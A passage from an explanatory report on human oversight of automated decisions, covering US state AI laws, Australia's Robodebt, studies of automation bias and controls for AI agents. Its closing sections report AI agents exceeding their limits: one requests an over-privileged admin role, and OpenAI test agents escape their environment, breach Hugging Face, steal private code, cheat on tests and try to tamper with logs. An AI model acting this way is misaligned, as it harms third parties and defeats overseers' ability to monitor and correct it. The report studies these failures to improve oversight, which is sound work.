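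Colorado's new law covers far more decisions than Article 22. Under the law, an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and affects the outcome (National Law Review, *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*, 2026). But a person whose rights a company ignores cannot sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

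He has already signalled restraint. His department published draft rules in October 2026 and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for a delay of at least twelve months. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that all enforcement is suspended because of a lawsuit by xAI. But that suit challenged the 2024 act, and the department would have little need to promise discretion if it could not enforce the new one.

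California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to make these decisions. If they rely on one primarily, a human must corroborate the result from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If that person can't confirm the result, the employer may not use it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reports an employee for chronic absence when her file shows she was on protected leave.

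Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on firms with harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). Unlike that bill, the final one does not cover hiring, promotion or independent contractors, so it doesn't protect the gig workers whom the EU directive is mainly about.

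Much will depend on the word "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define it. Suppose a manager dismisses a warehouse worker after software ranks him in the bottom 5 per cent and two colleagues complain about him. Under Colorado's law, the ranking clearly influenced the decision. In California, the employer can say that the complaints weighed more, and it then owes no corroboration or notice. The worker is unlikely to learn enough to prove otherwise, because the employer has not sent the notice that would tell him about the software.

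### Robodebt

All these laws give rights to individuals, but a program can repeat a mistake hundreds of thousands of times, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used the scheme to find welfare recipients who seemed to have earned more than they had declared.

The program took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the agency asked the person to explain. People who did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes several years old, received a demand based on the average.

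Averaging works only for people with a steady income, because benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job. She claimed a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reported no income. The program would spread her A$26,000 evenly over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, a simplified version of the real rule, she would appear to have been overpaid by A$450 in each fortnight she claimed. The agency would demand 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

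Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. The Australian agency presented an estimate and left people to prove it wrong, whereas the French law of 1978 usually required an organisation to show that contested data were right.

Some people appealed and won. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals set aside debts because average income was not evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The agency did not appeal these rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions made at this level. The agency cancelled the debts of those who had appealed but kept sending the same demands to everyone else for more than two years. A duty to change a system after a wrong decision, like the one in the Platform Work Directive, would have helped the people still receiving demands more than a better appeals process.

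The scheme ended after two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court with the help of legal aid lawyers. The government cancelled the first woman's debt. In November 2019, a few days after it stopped relying on averages alone, it accepted that the debt of the second woman, Deanna Amato, was invalid. It had already taken part of that debt from her tax refund.

In May 2020 the government promised to return the money. A year later, a Federal Court judge approved the settlement of a class action and gave the final figures. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. It repaid that sum and dropped its claims to the rest, about A$1 billion. The settlement added A$112 million for the time people had gone without their money, an average of less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

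The refund worked fairly well because the agency had a record of every payment and could return the money without asking people to apply. But someone who paid in 2016 waited about four years to get it back, and the agency's records didn't cover what had happened in between, such as taking out a loan to pay the debt or selling a car. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. Lawyers used the evidence it uncovered to reopen the compensation claim, and in September 2025, ten years after the first demands, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

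The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts. The commission was confident there had been other such deaths.

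## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Many of the rules described so far let a machine make or shape a decision as long as a person can review it. This assumes the reviewer will notice when the machine is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared this assumption with research on how people use algorithms. He collected 41 documents from around the world that call for human oversight of algorithms in government, including 23 laws and bills, and sorted them by their requirements.

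| What the document asks for | Number | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a person who changes nothing |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People often overrule the algorithm when it is right |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" |

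In documents that call for "meaningful" input, this usually means that reviewers have the authority to disagree, understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that any of these remedies works. Judges and many officials already have the authority to disagree. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. People also give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, often without realising it, so a judge who sees a risk score may think more about risk and less about other factors.

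Green also claims that oversight rules make faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges could disregard them, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that the scores are useless if they aren't allowed to affect sentences, and that if they are, a judge's discretion doesn't fix their flaws. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. These cases show that courts and agencies have used human review to defend algorithms, but not that they would have given up the algorithms without it.

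Green mentions one clear success, citing *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. The staff overrode many of its wrong scores.

### Better than people, worse than the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Because the experiments used different scoring systems, the researchers converted the results to a common measure, Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results.

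On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, an arrangement that many oversight rules call for.

One of the teams they cite gave similar people an equally accurate AI system for different tasks, with these results:

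| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The second result is a problem for oversight, since agencies often buy a system because it is more accurate than their staff.

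Whether human review improves decisions therefore depends on the alternative, so Green's critics and supporters can both cite the same meta-analysis. A hospital can expect better decisions if it adds AI advice to doctors working alone, but worse ones if it adds a doctor to an accurate program that would otherwise decide alone.

On average, neither explaining the AI's output nor stating its confidence made a significant difference. But results varied widely between experiments, and every experiment needed an agreed measure of success, which morally charged decisions lack.

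### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but people also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, known as algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' training and experience may have made them more sceptical, but don't seem to have made them more willing to accept good advice.

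Officials make both mistakes at work. According to Green, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Departing from a score is not in itself a mistake, since a judge may have a good reason that the score doesn't reflect, but this defence is less convincing when the departures vary with the defendant's race.

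In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct a program that discriminates. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game in which players could return borrowed money. They used the results to train programs to predict who would be a good employee or borrower. The "generic" programs took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" ones did not.

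The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair program and a third had advice from a generic one. The researchers warned those advised by the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

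The professionals followed both kinds of program equally often. Without advice, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair program, their preference for women disappeared. With the generic program, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians. Human oversight failed to correct the bias, even though the overseers knew about it.

They often rejected the program's advice, however. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following its advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion. A program can evidently make a group's decisions discriminatory even if people reject much of its advice, because a slight influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices.

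Follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest why authority to disagree may not be enough. The participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the program. If a bank tells loan officers they may overrule a score but doesn't say what would justify it, each officer has to rely on personal preferences.

Biased advice had a stronger effect in a University of Washington experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI advice to control how biased it was, and participants' choices mirrored the bias. Participants had little besides the advice to help them choose between equally qualified candidates, which may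 explain why the effect was stronger than in the European experiment.

### Doctors and language models

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate the language models that professionals now use. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from AI, summarises three later randomised trials. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 trial showed that a doctor with AI automatically does better than the AI alone.

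Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at when doctors change their minds. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. In their experiment, it used the language model Llama-4 Scout. Each of 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. They also judged whether the cited sources supported that answer.

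The share of correct answers rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's advice and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. CORA's citations helped them accept good advice but also made bad advice more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

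These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which wrong answers appeared well supported. A doctor who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result is a warning to designers who expect citations to solve the problem. A reviewer may treat a real guideline as proof of an answer even when the guideline covers a slightly different condition.

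A trial in lung pathology was more encouraging. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI output that pathologists saw was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Using a strict definition, the researchers found harm from adopting the wrong output in only 12 of those. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 mistakes, because they might have got some of those cases wrong without AI too.

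### When review adds mistakes

Reviewers can add more mistakes than they remove, even if they catch half of the mistakes a program makes. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions and overturn 3 per cent of the 9,800 right ones. They remove 100 mistakes and add 294, so the total rises from 200 to 394. Review would reduce mistakes here only if reviewers overturned fewer than 100 of the right decisions, or about 1 per cent.

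The limit depends on how accurate the program is. If it is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers correct a share *c* of its mistakes, they must overturn less than *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*) of its right decisions to reduce the total number of mistakes. The table assumes that reviewers correct half of the program's mistakes.

| Program's mistakes in 10,000 decisions | Share of right decisions that reviewers can overturn before review adds mistakes |
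|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.6% |
| 2,000 | 12.5% |

As programs improve, reviewers have to become more careful about disagreeing with them. A reviewer who was useful with an early version may do harm with a better one by working the same way.

The figures that Chanda and colleagues report allow a similar calculation for real doctors. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases. After seeing its answer, the doctors were right in 31 of those 92 cases, but wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right. The doctors made 215 mistakes without CORA and 128 with its help, and would have made 92 if they had accepted all its answers.

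This comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, since a multiple-choice question doesn't let them examine a patient or ask what the program has missed. But it shows that a reviewer can benefit greatly from a machine and still make its decisions worse.

Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally harmful. If the 10,000 decisions were refusals of a benefit, the reviewers would give money to 100 people whom the program wrongly refused and to 294 who were not entitled to it. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong payment, the review prevents slightly more harm than it causes. Someone has to decide how much worse a wrong refusal is before anyone can say whether the review is worthwhile.

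### What a second of review can achieve

Participants in these experiments had time to look at each case, unlike the Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each insurance refusal. ProPublica reported that the company's system let them refuse a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said that 50 refusals took about ten seconds, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

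They saved time almost entirely by not reading the files. The 300,000 claims they refused in two months would take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but 20,000 hours at four minutes each, which is the full-time work of about 60 doctors for two months.

In early 2022, Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes as the time for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Most drug requests were supposed to take two to five minutes. Some doctors complained that they could not do a good job in four minutes, according to a ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance.

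Cigna disputes the criticism. In response to a lawsuit by two of its members, the company said it uses technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, The Hospitalist reports. A quick refusal may well be correct if a claim lacks a required code, and the review times alone don't show how many refusals were wrong. But the reviews were too short for the doctors to have noticed anything in a patient's file that the program had missed.

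*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks may have increased automation bias, making people rely more on a program's advice. Approval can also become a habit, both for insurance doctors and for people whose AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) keep asking for permission.

### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent a mistake may still be held responsible for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technical system instead of the person.

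One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but designers had given them misleading information and managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters.

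In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The automation handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The plane stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The wings then met the oncoming air at an angle of 41 degrees, so steep that the computer classed its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. All 228 people on board died, less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

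News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun replacing them on this type of plane, though not yet on this one. Long periods of automated flight had also given the two junior pilots little practice in flying by hand, and they had to take over when flying was hardest.

Elish argues that people assign blame as if the operator still had the control that designers have given to the machine. She does not claim that operators are blameless, and she notes that automation has made air travel much safer. Her work complements Matthias's account of the responsibility gap, because her cases suggest that where such a gap exists, the public and the press will often blame someone anyway.

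People do not always blame the operator when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. After a sudden, highly publicised accident, people may instead settle on an explanation before anyone has examined the software.

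Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed the investigation rather than the technology, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have looked for other evidence, but did not choose to give the department such an inaccurate tool.

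This risk may also change how reviewers decide. A benefits officer who follows a program's advice can blame the program if something goes wrong, but one who overrules it has to defend the decision as their own. An officer who fears punishment for a mistaken override will overrule the program less often, even when the file supports doing so.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Researchers have tested several ways to improve review, with mixed results.

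| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Explaining the machine's output | No significant effect on average in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Training reviewers | Reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to Green |
| Giving reviewers authority to overrule | Common in practice, but Green finds that people often use it badly |
| Making reviewers decide before they see the advice | Has improved decisions in some experiments that Green cites |
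| Making reviewers answerable to others | Has reduced automation bias, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* |
| Requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval to overrule | In use in Allegheny County; Green called for researchers to evaluate it |
| Giving people and AI separate parts of a task | Positive but not statistically significant in three experiments reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues |

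Making reviewers decide before they see the program's answer keeps a record of their independent judgment. It also takes as long as doing the job by hand, which removes much of the reason for buying the program. The doctors in the CORA experiment worked this way, and some still changed right answers to wrong ones.

More time would help reviewers who now have only seconds per case, but it isn't clear how much is enough. In one trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about care and took longer, but the trial did not show that the extra time caused the improvement. An agency could test the effect of time by giving some reviewers four minutes per case and others ten, then comparing their mistakes.

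**Selective review** sends people only the cases where their review is most likely to help. Suppose the program in the earlier example marks 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and these contain 120 of its 200 mistakes. The same reviewers correct 60 of those mistakes and wrongly overturn about 26 of the 880 right decisions. The total falls from 200 mistakes to about 166, whereas it rose to 394 when they reviewed everything. They also have ten times as long for each case.

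The method works only if the program is uncertain about the decisions it gets wrong. In this example, nobody looks at the other 80 mistakes, because the program was confident about them. A program that applies the wrong legal rule may be confident every time, as the Australian system was when it cancelled payments, so an agency would still need to check a random sample of the remaining decisions. The cases the program is uncertain about may also be harder for people, who could overturn more than 3 per cent of the right decisions among them.

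A supervisor can measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes by adding cases with known answers to the reviewer's ordinary work, while making sure that the results affect nobody. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer catches 25 of 50 planted mistakes, the true rate at which they catch mistakes is probably between 36 and 64 per cent. A test of this size is precise enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything.

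Measuring how often reviewers overturn right decisions takes many more cases. Among 1,000 planted right decisions, a reviewer who overturns 1 per cent would change about 10, and one who overturns 3 per cent would change about 30. At five minutes each, those cases would take one person 83 hours, so an agency would have to combine the results of many reviewers. Planted cases also need a right answer, so they work better for testing whether a program has misread a payslip than whether an excuse is reasonable.

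### Evidence before an agency uses the system

Green proposes shifting attention from the person reviewing each case to the institution that chooses the system. A government agency would have to publish a report before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The report would have to justify the choice and show that any human oversight the agency relies on actually works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

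The agency would first ask whether the algorithm is acceptable. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police, because better accuracy or review would not make them just. For other uses, people's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm was unreliable and the decision needed a lot of discretion, people would decide alone. In cases between these two, people would decide without the algorithm unless tests showed that it improved their work.

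Those tests would start with members of the public in a laboratory, where experiments are quick and cheap, and continue with the officials who would use the program. A welfare agency could give 100 officials the same past cases with known outcomes, show the program's advice to half of them and compare the two groups' mistakes. An approved program would still be monitored because, as Green notes, judges' use of algorithms can change over time.

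Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, similarly proposed that organisations use human overseers only where evidence shows they can prevent harm in the case at hand. A related opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for mandatory tests of human oversight. It cited an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

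The European hiring and lending experiment shows that researchers can test oversight with more than a thousand professionals, but not that Green's whole procedure would lead to better decisions. For public approval, Green relies on existing models such as a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. A council can hold a department's leaders accountable for choosing a system, but it can also approve a bad one.

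Laboratory tests may also overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. An official may read a file carefully when researchers are watching, but less carefully on an ordinary day with 80 files to read. A realistic test would need a normal workload and mistakes as rare as they are at work. If half of the test cases are wrong, reviewers will be looking for errors, but at work they may see 49 right decisions for each wrong one.

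Green puts the burden of proof on agencies that want to introduce an algorithm, but not on officials who already decide without one. This protects people from untested algorithms, but it can also prolong bad human decisions. In Flint, for example, crews found far fewer defective water pipes after the city stopped using its prediction tool. A fair test would also measure the mistakes of the existing process, so that a council could compare officials alone, the algorithm alone and the two together before choosing.

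## How can people control AI agents that act for hours without supervision?

After one instruction to repair a program or tidy a database, an AI agent may open files, run commands and send messages for hours. Most older proposals for human control assume a single decision, such as a loan or a diagnosis, that a person can examine before it takes effect. An agent acts faster than anyone can approve its actions, so by the time a person objects to the tenth, the agent may have taken ninety more that depend on it.

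### Approving 200 actions or six

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer records, and the job takes 200 actions. The agent corrects addresses, spellings and labels in 194 of them, and staff could change these back. Nobody can reliably undo the other six: two permanent deletions, two payments and two emails to customers.

A manager who has to approve every action, at 15 seconds each, spends 50 minutes on the job, and the agent spends most of that time waiting. If she approves only the six, at two minutes each, she needs 12 minutes and can open the customer's file before agreeing to a deletion.

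Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to take individual actions. They reject 39 per cent of the whole plans it presents for approval. Most of the individual actions were probably safe, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

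A better test is whether people refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor working for Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do programming work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

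If the manager behaved like the testers and the agent tried to delete the wrong customer at its 150th action, she would stop it about one time in 20. If she had seen only a few earlier requests, she would stop it about one time in six. Asking her less often helps, but six requests still offer little protection if she reads them no more carefully than the testers did.

The agent could instead hold the six actions until it has finished the rest, then show them as one list with the customers' names, the amounts and the text of the emails. Users are willing to reject plans, which suggests they might read such a list more closely. But they may reject plans because they dislike the approach, so someone would have to test whether they also notice more mistakes.

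Anthropic has replaced most human approvals with a classifier that checks each action and blocks those it identifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. This "auto mode" has been the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans since August 2026. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent). People caught only six of those it missed, so together they would have let 110 through.

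These results come from a company promoting its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Still, the realistic alternative to auto mode is often no review at all, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

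### One action in the wrong group

A rule that requires an agent to ask for approval only before irreversible actions works if someone has correctly identified which actions are irreversible. Suppose a company's rules treat merging two customer records as reversible because the database keeps old versions. The agent merges the records of a father and son with the same name, and the system automatically emails the son a summary of the merged account. The company can restore the separate records, but the son has already learned what his father has been buying.

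The manager carefully approves six actions but never sees the seventh. Staff can separate the merged records but can't take back the email. If she had reviewed all 200 actions, she would at least have seen the merge, though she would probably have approved it. A wrong rule also causes the same error each time the agent applies it, so 30 mistaken merges could lead to 30 such emails.

It makes sense to treat unknown actions as irreversible, because wrongly classifying a reversible action this way leads only to one unnecessary request for approval. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) takes this approach in a scheme with five classes. R0 covers actions that only read data, R1 covers those that someone can reverse exactly, and R2 covers those that leave a small, acceptable difference after reversal. The strictest class, R4, includes messages to outsiders. By default, the software requests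 approval for actions in R2 and above.

The scheme sets three conditions for exact reversal. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the agent's action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The merge fails the third condition because the son has read the email.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools, meaning functions that an agent can use, such as one that sends a message. They put 333 in R0 and 115 (21.5 per cent) in R4. These labels are drafts, and a second look can easily change them. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with the help of AI, 75 ratings matched the original label, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. This was not an independent check, since Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches. The sample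 also included every tool in R1 and R2, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole list.

The scheme may not reduce approval requests much either. In recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. The scheme did better on attacks, flagging the harmful action in all 29 cases where the researchers could identify one, while the simple rule flagged 18. It flagged the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a website as a possible leak.

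The harmless runs averaged about seven actions, so they are weak evidence about a job with 200. The customer records example needs far fewer approvals because 194 of the actions are easy to reverse. But an agent that spends the day answering customers' emails would need approval for almost everything it does.

### Permissions, records and earlier states

A company can also avoid requests by removing powers that the job doesn't require. An agent that corrects addresses doesn't need to make payments. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude, asked to set up access for reading billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. A stricter option is a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from everything else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but high-maintenance, because someone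 has to configure each new capability.

When an agent acts, it has to save the information people would need to undo the action, because a log of what it did is not enough. An entry such as "merged records 41 and 87" shows an investigator what happened, but staff need copies of both original records to separate them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback (returning to an earlier state) "the rarest capability" and finds that few systems can reverse outside effects such as payments or deletions.

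Researchers have built several systems to fill this gap. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions it has taken, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a severity measure shows that the situation has worsened. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the work. After a failure, it runs these actions in reverse order. In the customer records example, SagaLLM could restore each old address but could do little about a sent email beyond apologizing.

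In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent that gets stuck can ask to return to an earlier point. The agent gives a reason, but a separate reviewer decides whether to allow the return, and the agent can't choose how far back to go. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that the system can always return the agent itself to an earlier state by deleting the latest part of the text the agent works from. Changes in the outside world are harder to reverse.

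Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to restore a file after an agent had changed it and a colleague had then added to it. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's additions. Restoring it only if nobody had edited it since the agent did protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. Merging the old version with the colleague's additions worked when the agent and the colleague had edited separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

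### Singapore's framework

Singapore was the first country to publish a governance framework specifically for AI agents. Its digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the framework, issued an updated version on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

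Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adopting technical controls and processes, and enabling users to act responsibly. The company might start by denying the customer records agent access to payments and naming the manager who answers for its work. It could then add logs and a way to stop the agent, and teach staff which mistakes to look for.

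The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. If the son sues over the email, for example, the company can't blame the agent. That gives companies a reason to follow the advice, but only if someone notices the harm and can trace it to them.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

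In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The table combines accounts from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

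| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July problems didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity made an internal software service fail | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations |
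| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, which had begun on 11 July | It removed the intruder and told the public, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI received another alert and found the link to Hugging Face | It began stopping the evaluations, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time. On 27 June, its staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, so a stop button would not have helped.

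OpenAI had programs that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, but didn't run them on these evaluations. The company says the current version of these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the programs after learning what to look for.

Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the choice made in June, because staff now pause when in doubt. But an agent can do a lot in half an hour. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events over a weekend, or about 120 every half hour if spread evenly over three days. OpenAI wants systems that can eventually shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

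Hugging Face repaired much of the damage. It replaced passwords and other credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and used AI to reconstruct the attack from its log in hours instead of days. But it couldn't make the stolen information secret again. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and some had copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI can delete its own copies but not any that other people made.

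Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), also examined the incident, working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the research organisation Redwood Research. In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that their attempts to cheat on the test sometimes included trying to tamper with logs. People therefore need to keep an agent's records where the agent can't change them.

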